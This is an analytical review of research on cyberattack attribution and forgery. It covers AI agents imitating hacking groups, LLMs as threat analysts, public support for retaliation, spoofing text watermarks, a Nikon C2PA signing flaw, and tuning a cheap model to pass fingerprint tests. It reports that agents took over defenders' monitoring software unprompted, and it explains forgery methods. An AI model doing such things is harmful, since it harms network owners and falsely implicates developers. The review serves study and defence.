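In a hacking contest the organisers know who carried out each attack, so researchers can count how often an attribution method identifies the wrong culprit. Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues did this in *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), using traffic from the 2013 contest at DEF CON, a hackers' convention. Twenty teams each defended a small network while attacking the others, and the recorded traffic contained about 10 million attacks.

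For each attack, the researchers knew the time, the target, the service under attack and the payload, meaning the data or code the attacker sent. They trained four standard machine-learning programs to name the attacking team from this information, using the first 90% of the attacks on each target, and tested them on the last 10%.

The best program named the right team 37% of the time on average, and the other three were right 26% to 31% of the time. A blind guess among the 19 possible attackers would be right 5.3% of the time. Always naming the target's most frequent attacker would be a harder baseline to beat, but Nunes and colleagues don't report how well that would have done.

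They blame deception for most of the errors, but they use the word in an unusual way, to mean that several teams used the same payload against the same target. Just under 35% of the distinct attacks were of this kind. Teams that reused a payload after another team had introduced it launched almost 90% of all attacks, counting repeats.

The contest rewarded successful attack and defence, which gave teams an ordinary reason to reuse payloads that worked. Nothing in the data shows that any team wanted another to take the blame, so the study is about shared tools rather than false flags.

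The finding about errors also doesn't show that copying caused them. If almost nine in ten attacks used a copied payload, those attacks would account for almost nine in ten errors even if they were no harder to attribute than the rest. The researchers would need to compare the error rates for copied and uncopied payloads, and they don't. Copying must cause some errors, though. If three teams use a payload equally often against the same target, a program that goes only by the payload can't be right more than a third of the time.

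Average accuracy rose slightly, to 42%, when the researchers removed some of the copies from the training data, keeping for each payload only the three teams that had used it most. They chose three because it gave the best result, and they mention no separate data for making that choice, so part of the gain may be luck. The effect also varied widely by target, with accuracy rising from 41% to 68% for attacks on one team and falling from 48% to 16% for attacks on another.

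When the researchers kept only the team that had used each payload first, accuracy fell to 34%. Knowing who introduced a tool was less useful than knowing who had been using it since. Analysts of real malware face the same difficulty when tools leak or pass between groups. The programs could also assume that the culprit was one of 19 known teams, which analysts can't do.

### AI agents in the style of five hacking groups

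In *Synthetic APTs*, a June 2026 paper, researchers told AI agents to imitate five advanced persistent threats (APTs), the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded hacking groups. The five were APT28, APT29, Sandworm, Lazarus and APT41, a Chinese group that spies for the state and also steals for profit. Several of the researchers work for the Spanish company Alias Robotics.

All five attackers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used each group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that known hackers use, to write instructions describing the group's aims, habits and preferred techniques. Within each test network, all five attackers received the same order to attack, so only the description of the group varied.

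A second AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. The researchers ran every combination of five groups, two networks and two defending models, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each. On the enterprise network, which imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in every run. On the military network, which had stronger barriers between its parts, the defenders won or the run ended in stalemate.

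The researchers then listed the techniques the agents used and checked how many appeared in the assigned group's public profile. The table gives the results for the enterprise network.

| Group the agents imitated | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
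| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

These percentages don't account for techniques that a group normally uses but the agent left out. Across the 20 runs, the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques that the profile listed and the network allowed. According to the researchers, all five imitations lacked some of the most telling habits: breaking in through targeted emails, using custom malware, encrypting the traffic that controls it and removing traces. The instructions for Sandworm mentioned the false clues in Olympic Destroyer, so a faithful imitation might also have planted clues pointing to someone else, but the paper describes no such attempt.

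On the military network, the agents didn't get far and used only 4% to 8% of the listed techniques. They mostly searched for ways in and guessed passwords, which hackers of every kind do.

### Has attribution by tradecraft collapsed?

The paper's subtitle is "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", where TTP is the industry's term for tradecraft. The researchers argue that the agents imitated the groups well enough to be mistaken for them. But they didn't ask any analyst to identify the attackers or try any attribution software on the evidence, so it's unknown whether the imitations would have fooled anyone.

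The match scores can't fill this gap, because the researchers used the same public profiles to instruct the agents and to score them. A high score shows that Claude followed its instructions. A real investigator might also know things about Lazarus that MITRE hasn't published and that an agent working from the public page couldn't imitate. The scoring wasn't independent either, because the model that carried out the attacks also made the first list of techniques from the logs, which a human supervisor then corrected. The paper doesn't say that the supervisor was unaware of which group each agent was meant to imitate.

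A more serious problem is that the researchers report how well each agent matched its own group but not how well it matched the other four. An agent told to imitate Lazarus, a North Korean group, might have matched APT29, a Russian one, just as well. The appendix allows a rough check. It lists about 26 techniques from the Lazarus profile as used by the Lazarus agents, and about four in five of those are also on its list for APT29. Most of what made the agents look like Lazarus could therefore equally have made them look like APT29.

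The researchers say the groups became partly distinguishable late in an attack, and they name one characteristic technique for each of APT28, APT29 and APT41. But each of those techniques also appears in their results for a run where the agent was imitating another group. With two enterprise runs per group, it is hard to distinguish a group's style from the opportunities that one network happened to offer.

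The researchers partly concede the point in their discussion, writing that the agents' traces bear little resemblance to the assigned profiles and that a defender couldn't tell the groups apart because the imitation was "too generic". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that anyone with such a model could now impersonate a chosen state, because if all AI-run attacks look alike, they don't look like Lazarus in particular.

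Generic tradecraft would still help an attacker who hides behind a suspect. Techniques that every AI agent uses have a likelihood ratio of 1, so finding them leaves the victim's existing suspicion unchanged. An attacker who wants to frame a rival gains much less, because he needs evidence against that rival in particular.

In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the agents took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control other machines. No group's profile included this tactic, and nobody had told the agents to use it. The researchers think it makes attribution even harder, because it points to no known group. But it might also help investigators by revealing that the attacker used an AI agent.

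It is unclear whether it would, since human intruders might have done the same on a network where this software was so poorly protected. The experiment had no human attackers and no agents without an assigned group, so there is nothing to compare the habit with. The habit may also be peculiar to Claude Opus 4.6 or to the software that ran the agents. The researchers acknowledge both limits and say that early tests with different software and another network reproduced the distinctive habits of two groups, APT28 and APT29. Even a reliable sign of AI would identify the kind of tool but not who used it.

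Investigators also have evidence other than tradecraft. In the SolarWinds case, the code and the choice of victims helped to identify APT29. The agents in the experiment had no custom malware to compare, and the researchers chose the victims for them.

The paper declares no competing interests, although Alias Robotics develops and sells AI security tools and another partner, CYBER RANGES, provides the kind of test networks used in the study. Both companies could benefit from alarm about AI attackers. This is a reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Analysts could examine attacks by human teams, by agents with an assigned group and by agents without one, and say who they thought was responsible without being told the answer beforehand.

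The experiment does support the claim that imitating a group's tradecraft now takes less effort. It used to take a skilled team that had studied the tradecraft. Here, a public web page turned into instructions of at most a few thousand words was enough to produce a partial imitation that ran for hours without further human help. The researchers didn't measure the cost or compare the result with a human team's, so the size of the saving is unknown.

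### Language models as analysts

Investigators have more reports about attacks than they can read, so some want language models to do part of the work. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) on 350 reports about 86 hacking groups. They wanted to see whether the good results in earlier studies, which had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs, would hold for full reports of about 3,000 words.

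In one task, the model read a report whose writer had already named the culprit, and had to extract the name, when the campaign started, the software flaws the attackers exploited and how they got in. In the other task, the model received a group's name and description and had to recall facts such as its home country, its goals and whether it worked for a state. Neither task required the model to solve a case from raw evidence.

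The models extracted the right group from only 87% to 89% of the reports, even though the reports named it. Mezzi and colleagues explain that a report about one group often mentions others that have used the same methods, and that a model may confuse them. Models should be especially prone to this error with reports about false flags, which discuss both the attacker and the group it imitated.

Adding worked examples to the instructions reduced the models' accuracy on group names to between 82% and 84%. Fine-tuning (further training on similar reports) reduced it to between 68% and 80%. Both remedies helped with some tasks. For example, fine-tuning made Gemini much better at identifying how the attackers got in.

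In the recall task, the models named the right country for 70% to 78% of the groups. Two of them named the right type of group, such as criminal, spy or nation-state actor, only 2% of the time. That is suspiciously low, because random guessing among a few types should do much better. Perhaps the types overlap, and the models and the people who labelled the data classified state spies differently.

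Mezzi and colleagues conclude that the models are inconsistent, but the differences they measured are small. They gave each model the same input ten times, with settings that make its answers as repeatable as possible. The ranges they calculated for average performance were at most 2 percentage points wide for extraction and 6 points for recall. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change. A model that blamed Russia for one attack and China for another could swap the two answers and get the same score. The study doesn't show how often a model would name a different culprit if an analyst asked again.

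Their evidence on confidence comes from GPT-4o alone. They compared the probability the model gave its answers with the share that were right. The average gap was 16 percentage points for group names and 19 points for countries. This measure doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. The clearest case of overconfidence came after fine-tuning, when GPT-4o recalled almost none of the software flaws correctly but was still very confident.

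Overconfidence is dangerous for a victim who retaliates only above a certain level of certainty. GPT-4o identified the right country 70% of the time without examples or fine-tuning. If the 19-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy was all overconfidence, it would have reported about 89% confidence. A victim with a 75% threshold would then retaliate on answers that were right only 70% of the time.

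Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better. The study leaves open the larger question of whether false flags would fool a model, because Mezzi and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers who try to deceive it. An experiment to test this would have to give models the raw evidence, include planted clues in some cases, and count how often the models blamed the party the forger meant to frame.

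### How sure the public wants to be

A government that has been attacked also has to consider whether its public would support retaliation. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) ran a survey experiment in which people read about an attack and said whether they supported a response. The experiment varied whether the attack was physical or digital, how much damage it did, how long it took to come to light and how certain the attribution was.

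Hedgecock and Sukin found that people supported retaliation less when an attack took a long time to discover or when it was uncertain who carried it out. They call these two features together covertness, and it affected support more than anything else they varied. Covertness also reduced support for retaliation after physical attacks. Since cyberattacks are more often covert, this may explain an earlier finding that Americans are less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

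If this is right, a framer should want the victim to discover the attack soon and find seemingly clear evidence against the rival. A spy who uses a false flag as a backup would rather the victim never discovered the attack.

Hedgecock and Sukin found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, but other surveys found that damage affects people's responses. In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), people chose harsher responses as the harm increased, especially if the attack killed people. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps and Das, 2017) varied both the attribution and the type of attack, and Hedgecock and Sukin cite it among studies that found support for retaliation when there were casualties. The results may be compatible if certainty mainly affects whether people want to retaliate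 and damage affects how harshly.

The most direct evidence about suspects comes from Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*. They showed 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked which response they preferred. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40% sure that the United Kingdom had in the other. The researchers also varied the kind of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

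Public support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports a threshold for public support of about 60% certainty, though it varied with the suspect. At 50% certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

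A threshold of 60% is low if the government's estimate is accurate, because retaliation at that level would hit the wrong country in two cases out of five. The difference between China and Britain means a framer needs less convincing evidence against a country the public already regards as a rival. But the experiment can't show why people treated the two countries differently. They may have thought China was more likely to be guilty than the stated 50%. If the agencies had already taken China's record into account, these people were counting it twice. Alternatively, they may have accepted the 50% but thought wrongly punishing an ally would be worse than wrongly punishing a rival.

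In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the two explanations correspond to separate quantities, the defender's belief that a suspect is guilty and the value to the defender of retaliating against that suspect. Better evidence of innocence could correct a mistaken belief that China is guilty, but it wouldn't make people care as much about wronging China as about wronging Britain.

In *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, Gomez (2019) used short invented cases to study why states blame the wrong country for cyber operations. He writes in his summary that people are more likely to overestimate a suspect's guilt when the suspect has a history of belligerence, even when other information contradicts that judgment.

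The order of the information also mattered. Participants learned how often states were behind cyber operations in general and how accurate the attribution was in the particular case. When they read about the accuracy first, they thought the suspected country was noticeably more likely to be responsible, although Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order. This suggests that an early accusation may keep its influence after investigators publish reasons to doubt it, as may have happened with the early theories about Olympic Destroyer from Intezer and others.

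Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, also found that American opinion was polarised, particularly about how much of a threat Russia posed in cyberspace. They tested how endorsements by politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organisations affected people's confidence in an accusation and their support for retribution. Part of the public can therefore see a country as the usual suspect while the rest does not, which would make planted evidence against that country more persuasive to some voters than to others.

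None of these studies isolates the effect of a suspect's reputation on support for retaliation. Gomez comes closest, but he reports an effect on judgements of guilt. Jardine and colleagues measured preferences about retaliation, but China and Britain differ in many ways besides their reputation for hacking, including their military power and relations with the United States. A cleaner experiment would describe two otherwise identical countries, one with a record of cyberattacks and one without, and give the same evidence against each.

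It should also tell some participants that other attackers often imitate the notorious country. People who reason as the game-theory models assume would then trust the evidence against that country less. None of these surveys tested whether real people would do so. Participants in the survey by Jardine and colleagues saw the government's certainty as a percentage, so a forgery that had deceived the government would have appeared to them only as a higher percentage.

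## Experiments on forging watermarks and signed provenance records

A watermark detector outputs a score, and a successful forgery gets a high score just as genuine watermarked text does. Since 2025, several teams have measured how often they can get high scores for text that the watermarked model didn't write. Their best methods succeeded at least half the time against the most widely studied kind of watermark, without the developer's secret key. Signed provenance records have a stronger mathematical basis, but in 2025 a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated picture.

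### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the scheme that most of these experiments attack. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, favoring high scores. To add the watermark, the developer's software combines the previous token with a secret key to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary as "green", then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly so that the model picks them more often. Each new token leads to a new green list.

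The change affects word choice only where several words would fit. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama", whether or not that word is green. The mark is therefore weak in computer code, familiar quotations and other predictable text.

Anyone with the key can recreate the green lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model. The detector then calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

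z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The denominator is the standard deviation of G for a writer who ignores the lists.

In a text of 200 tokens with a green share of 25%, chance alone would produce an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. To pass a threshold of z = 4, the text needs at least 75 green tokens, since 74 gives a score of 3.9. By this formula, normal human writing would pass about 3 times in 100,000.

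Watermarked text usually clears the threshold easily. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested texts of 200 tokens with a green share of 50%, where 129 green tokens are enough to pass. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed. Most of the failures were predictable passages, often memorised by the model.

### What the false-positive rate leaves out

The rate of 3 in 100,000 applies only to writers who know nothing about the green lists, so it doesn't cover a forger who has learned part of them. Flagging the forger's text is not strictly an error, because the test only rules out a writer with no knowledge of the lists. It is a mistake, though, to conclude from the flag that the developer's model wrote the text.

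The calculated false positive rate can be too low even for honest writers. The formula treats each token's colour as independent, but the second word of a repeated pair gets the same colour each time. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article about him gains a green token whenever it gives his full name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. Tests in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found more false positives than the formula predicts.

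Anyone who can use the key to detect the watermark can also use it to add the watermark to text, so a developer can't safely publish the key or give it to many outsiders. Investigators then depend on the developer to run the test, even if the developer is a suspect with an interest in the result. The developer could instead let others submit texts to an online detector, but forgers could then use the detector to check their work.

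### Three ways to spoof a text watermark

An attacker without the key can try to learn the pattern by sending the watermarked model many requests and studying which tokens it favours after which others. He doesn't need to learn every green list. If he can guess some of the green tokens that follow common words, he can use them more often in his own text.

An attacker can also train his own model on text from the watermarked model. His model picks up the preference for green tokens along with the style.

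The simplest method is to alter genuine watermarked text. The attacker asks the model for something harmless, then changes a few words to reverse its meaning or insert something offensive. Suppose a genuine text of 200 tokens has 120 green ones, again with a green share of 25%, which gives a score of 11.4. The attacker replaces ten tokens. Each replacement can remove two green tokens, since it also changes the green list for the next token. At worst, 100 green tokens remain and the score falls to 8.2, still far above the threshold.

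This weakness comes from watermarks' resistance to editing, which developers want. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of its tokens or more. A forger can therefore edit a watermarked text without losing the mark.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds another kind of attack, in which the forger queries the detector and revises the text until it passes. This usually takes many queries, and the developer can prevent it by keeping the detector private. None of the attacks in the experiments below needed a detector.

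### Training a model to carry someone else's mark

An, Park and colleagues forged watermarks in *DITTO* (October 2025), starting from 10,000 outputs of the watermarked model. The attacker trains a small model on these outputs and compares its token preferences before and after training. The difference approximates the watermark. The attacker then amplifies this difference and adds it to the token preferences of their own model as it generates text.

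The watermarked models were two versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The attacker's models had 3 billion and 1 billion. An and colleagues set the detector to a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The last column of the table shows how often the detector flagged text by the attacker's model before the attack.

| Watermarked model and task | Genuine text flagged | Forged text flagged | Unmarked text flagged |
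| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, book reports | 75% | 70% | 9% |
| Llama 8B, creative writing | 82% | 93% | 14% |
| Llama 3B, book reports | 79% | 99% | 8% |
| Llama 3B, creative writing | 68% | 86% | 11% |

In three of the four rows, the detector accepted forged text more often than genuine text. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1% the detector still accepted 51% to 97% of the forgeries, compared with 61% to 74% of the genuine texts.

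The exact figures may be unreliable. An and colleagues report 93% for creative writing in one set of results and 76% in another, for what appears to be the same test. The values in the last column are also 8 to 14 times higher than the roughly 1% expected if the detector worked as intended. But false alarms on that scale explain only a small part of the forgeries' success.

The method also worked against SynthID, a Google watermark that changes how the model chooses among likely tokens instead of raising the scores of a green list. On creative writing, the detector flagged 84% to 89% of the forgeries. On book reports, it flagged 13% and 6% of the forgeries, compared with 9% and 7% of unmarked text, so the forgery had hardly any effect. The book-report results are evidence against An and colleagues' conclusion that their method can universally imitate such marks. When the watermarked model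 came from a different family than the attacker's, the detector flagged 43% to 55% of the forgeries.

An and colleagues judged text quality by perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text. The forgeries had about the same perplexity as genuine watermarked text, or lower. This suggests the forgeries were fluent, but dull and repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

When An and colleagues used training alone, without the later step that strengthens the mark, the green-list detector still flagged 34% to 93% of the resulting text. A company that trains its model on a competitor's output only to improve the model may therefore also pick up the competitor's watermark, so a wrongly credited text doesn't prove that anybody meant to frame the competitor.

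### Putting the mark on a chosen message

To frame a developer, an attacker usually needs to put the developer's watermark on a particular message. DITTO tested only whether a detector would accept text written by the attacker's model. *RLSpoofer*, published by Huang and colleagues in April 2026, set a harder task, in which the attacker's model had to rewrite a given text so that the detector accepted it and its meaning scored as sufficiently similar on an automatic measure.

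Their attacker needs only 100 pairs of texts, each made up of an ordinary text and a version rewritten by the watermarked model, here Llama 8B. Huang and colleagues call the ordinary texts human, but another language model wrote them. The attacker trains a model by rewarding it for choosing words that are more likely in the watermarked versions, especially where several words would fit, and for keeping the meaning. Training a model with 4 billion parameters took about an hour and a half on four professional graphics cards.

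Huang and colleagues tested five attacking models against six watermarks, using 400 texts for each combination. They compared their method with DITTO and with plain training on 10,000 pairs. The table shows the share of texts that passed the detector and kept their meaning, as a range across the five models.

| Watermark | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs | Plain training, 10,000 pairs | DITTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
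| Standard green list | 52–58% | 36–60% | 1–37% |
| EWD, a variant of it | 54–57% | 42–56% | 8–56% |
| SWEET, another variant | 51–55% | 20–50% | 7–43% |
| Unigram, with one fixed green list | 50–55% | 14–28% | 0–2% |
| Permute-and-flip | 29–62% | 6–9% | 4–8% |
| PMark | 30–36% | 20–23% | 11–18% |

DITTO does much worse here than in its own tests, largely because the forged texts must also keep their meaning. With the largest attacking model, 94% of DITTO's texts passed the EWD detector, but only 56% passed and kept their meaning. The figures for RLSpoofer were 87% and 57%, so forging is much easier with both methods when the forger doesn't care what the text says.

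When the attacking models were larger, plain training succeeded about as often as RLSpoofer on the standard green list. In the comparison on EWD, an AI judge also rated the text from plain training higher, at 7.7 against 6.7. RLSpoofer's main advance is that it needs a hundredth as much material, an amount any user could collect in an afternoon without attracting attention.

Huang and colleagues report 62% for permute-and-flip in their summary, but that figure looks unreliable because the same model reached about 21% with 50 pairs and 25% with 200. They suggest that this watermark is harder to learn from more data, though the training may simply be unstable.

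A model trained to forge SWEET also passed the permute-and-flip detector 47% of the time, which is hard to explain because the two schemes mark text in different ways. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping weaknesses. The test versions might also have had more in common than two competing companies' watermarks would.

A success rate of about 50% may be enough for a framer who can publish several texts. If each text independently has a 50% chance of passing the detector, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will pass. Without access to the detector, he can't tell which texts pass, but he may not need to know.

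### Learning the pattern directly

In *MarkSec* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues mostly studied how to remove watermarks, but they included a small test of two methods that learn the green lists directly. They ran each method against four settings of the standard scheme on Llama 8B, producing 100 texts per setting.

DE-MARK forges a watermark by sending the watermarked model about 20,000 queries to find out which tokens it favours. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of these forgeries and none of the ordinary text. But only 47% to 64% both passed the detector and got an acceptable quality grade from an automatic judge. Each forgery took about seven minutes to produce, not counting the preparation.

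The other method, JSV, works from a collection of 30,000 texts instead of targeted queries. The detector accepted 0% to 1% of its forgeries. In the tests by An and colleagues, the same method reached 10% to 42% against the same kind of watermark. Because results can differ this much between studies, a failed attack in one study is weak evidence that a watermark is safe.

The detector recognised only 56% to 80% of genuine watermarked texts in the *MarkSec* runs. If a text were either genuine or a DE-MARK forgery, a positive result would therefore make forgery slightly more likely.

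In all three studies, the researchers tested their attacks on openly available models with known watermarks, not on commercial services. The results therefore don't show how well the attacks would work against a company that limits queries, watches for suspicious requests or keeps its watermarking scheme secret.

### Defences and their limits

Keeping the key secret is necessary but not sufficient, since none of these attackers had it. Switching at random among many keys should help more, because the preferences an attacker sees in the output then partly cancel out. Huang and colleagues note that some of the marks they forged have a learnable pattern because the key stays fixed.

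The detector then has to try every key, which makes a chance match more likely. With 1,000 keys and the threshold at 4, the false-positive rate would rise from 3 in 100,000 to about 3%. The developer could bring the rate back down by raising the threshold. In the earlier example of 200 tokens, this would be a modest increase, from 75 green tokens to 84.

Replacing the key every month would be less effective. The detector must still accept old keys because people will want to check old texts, so a forger who has learned last year's pattern can pass off a new text as an old one. RLSpoofer also needs so few samples that an attacker could learn each new key soon after it is introduced.

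A statistical test could reveal signs of forgery in text that passes the detector. A forger who learned the pattern from samples knows it best after common word sequences. In DITTO, for example, the sequences that appeared most often in the training data have the most influence. A genuine mark should be about as strong after rare sequences as after common ones, as long as the text is equally predictable. A developer with the key could therefore check whether the mark is weaker after rare sequences. In 2024, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues proposed ways to detect spoofing. The success rates above come from ordinary detectors, so a forgery counted as a success might still have failed such a test.

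Forged watermarks can also be suspiciously strong. In DITTO's book reports from the smaller Llama, the watermark signal in the typical forgery was far less likely to have arisen by chance than the signal in the typical genuine text. A detector could treat an extreme score as suspicious, much as Kaspersky's analysts distrusted a perfect match in the Olympic malware. But a careful forger could reduce the strength of the watermark, which is adjustable in DITTO.

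Neither of these tests would catch altered text, because most of its mark is genuine. To detect such changes, An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, trained a model that reads a text and chooses the green list according to the meaning of the whole text. The training rewards a mark that survives rewording but disappears when someone inserts hate speech or turns praise into criticism.

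The team measured how often an altered watermarked text scored higher than an ordinary text without a watermark. A result of 50% would mean the detector does no better than chance at distinguishing the two.

| What happened to the watermarked text | Standard green list | Mark tied to meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99–100% | 95–98% |
| Someone reworded it | 67–78% | 95–100% |
| Someone inserted hate speech | 99–100% | 1–5% |
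| Someone reversed its sentiment | 94–99% | 25–37% |

The new mark survived rewording better and nearly always disappeared after hate speech was inserted. It disappeared less reliably when the sentiment was reversed, and the altered text still scored higher than ordinary text in up to 37% of comparisons.

However, the team tested the model only on the two kinds of malicious change used in its training. Someone trying to frame a developer might prefer to change a name, a dose or a date, and the results don't show whether such changes would make the mark disappear. The developer would also have to retrain the system for every new language model. The team didn't test the system against forgers who learn the pattern from samples, as in DITTO and RLSpoofer.

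### What a signed provenance record proves

Digital signatures use separate keys for signing and checking, which avoids the problem of a key that both makes and detects the mark. The signer keeps the signing key secret. The checking key can't be used to sign, so publishing it lets anyone check a signature without helping a forger.

The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard uses such signatures for the provenance records that cameras and editing programs attach to files. A certificate links the signing key to a device or company. heise online's *Photo news* compares this with the padlock in a web browser, which depends on a certificate that the website must renew and the issuer can revoke.

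A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed this exact file, and that nobody has changed the signed data since. It doesn't show that the picture is true, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or a computer screen. The signature also doesn't identify who took the picture. A missing record proves little, because anyone can remove it and most pictures never had one.

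To create a false record in someone else's name, an attacker could steal the secret key or trick a device that holds it into signing the wrong thing. Nikon's camera was tricked this way.

### The Nikon camera that signed an AI picture

Nikon (2024) announced that its Z6III camera would get a C2PA function to help verify that pictures were authentic, with news agencies among the first to receive it. The function arrived in a later software update.

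PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (4 September 2025) described a flaw that a camera owner, Adam Horshack, had found. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and it accepted an unsigned picture from another camera as one of them. It then signed the result as a picture it had taken. Horshack's example showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!". According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, the online checker run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance records, passed the picture as genuine.

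The camera had signed a picture whose contents it hadn't captured. The checker correctly reported the signature as valid, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service behind the function the next day without saying what was wrong, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon later confirmed it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued.

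The suspension only stopped other owners from installing a certificate, so it did not affect cameras that already had one. Horshack then got a signature for an entirely AI-generated picture he had made of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI picture. An expert looking for signs of a photographed screen, such as reflections or a visible grid of pixels, would have found none.

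Revoking the certificates works only if the people who check pictures find out about it. heise online reported that other checking sites still accepted the false pictures, and agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon couldn't solve the problem alone. A framed party that proves a signature was obtained by trickery also depends on every checker to act on the proof.

Revocation also affects honest photographers, because it covers every certificate Nikon had issued, not just the one Horshack used. A checker that rejects all pictures signed with those certificates will reject genuine news photographs, but a checker that still accepts the older pictures may let through forgeries made before anyone reported the flaw. Photographers would then need other evidence, such as neighbouring frames or witnesses, to show their pictures are real.

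## Experiments on forging model fingerprints and on false claims of theft

A model fingerprint identifies the model itself, whereas a watermark or signed record is attached to one text or picture. Developers want to use fingerprints to catch people who copy their models, and customers want to use them to check that an online service runs the model it advertises. Since 2023, researchers have made a cheap model pass as a more expensive one and have prepared evidence of theft that also matches models that weren't stolen. One kind of signature appears too expensive to forge for a large private model, but it can't be read from ordinary text.

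### How to recognise a model

Someone who can only send questions to a model can try to identify it by asking ones that different models answer differently. LLMmap does this with questions such as "Which model is this?". A classifier trained on answers from 52 models then picks the most likely model.

Other methods look for statistical differences in models' answers to ordinary questions. LLM-idiosyncrasies trains a classifier to tell two models apart by how they write. Model Equality Testing (MET) collects answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model it advertises, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

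An investigator who has the weights can compare them directly, or compare the internal signals they produce. Developers of private models rarely share their weights, so this works mainly for models with published weights.

A developer can also train secret responses into the model in advance. For an image classifier, these might be random labels, such as "cat" or "lorry", for a set of abstract patterns. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the same wrong answers, so a model that does is probably a copy.

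### Removal and forgery

A fingerprint can fail if a thief removes it, which lets a copied model go undetected, or if somebody forges it, which gets an innocent developer blamed. To test for removal, researchers copy a model, train the copy further or delete some of its weights, and check whether the method still recognises it. Testing for forgery requires an opponent who tries to produce a match between two unrelated models.

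Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 schemes for deciding whether a model is a stolen copy, and concluded that most work in the field had concentrated on thieves rather than false accusers. Most of the schemes don't explicitly require the owner to register the secret test samples with a date, and some don't mention registration. Without a dated record, an accuser could study the suspect's model, find pictures it labels oddly, and falsely claim to have chosen them before the model existed.

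As with watermarks, counting accidental matches doesn't fill this gap.

### A cheap model that passes as an expensive one

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, consider a company that charges for a strong model and secretly runs a weaker one. Some customers test which model they are getting, so the company tunes the weak model to answer the test questions as the strong one would. They assume the company knows the testing method and the kind of questions, but not the exact ones, which is reasonable because people will only trust an audit whose method is public.

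The company tunes the weak model by training it on the strong model's answers to similar questions. This takes little compute because the training leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. For one pair of models, the best result on each of the three tests came from a version trained only on written answers, which any paying customer of the strong model could collect.

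The table shows how often each test accepted the weak model as the strong one, before and after tuning. The rate for the genuine strong model is in brackets. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Weak model and the one it imitates | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | MET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
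| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) as medium (14B) | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

For Gemma, LLMmap accepted the genuine strong model 92% of the time, the untuned weak model 12% of the time and the tuned weak model 95% of the time. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.12, or about 7.7, in favour of the genuine model over the untuned one. Against the tuned model, the ratio is 0.92 / 0.95, or about 0.97, so a customer who expects this kind of cheating learns almost nothing from a pass.

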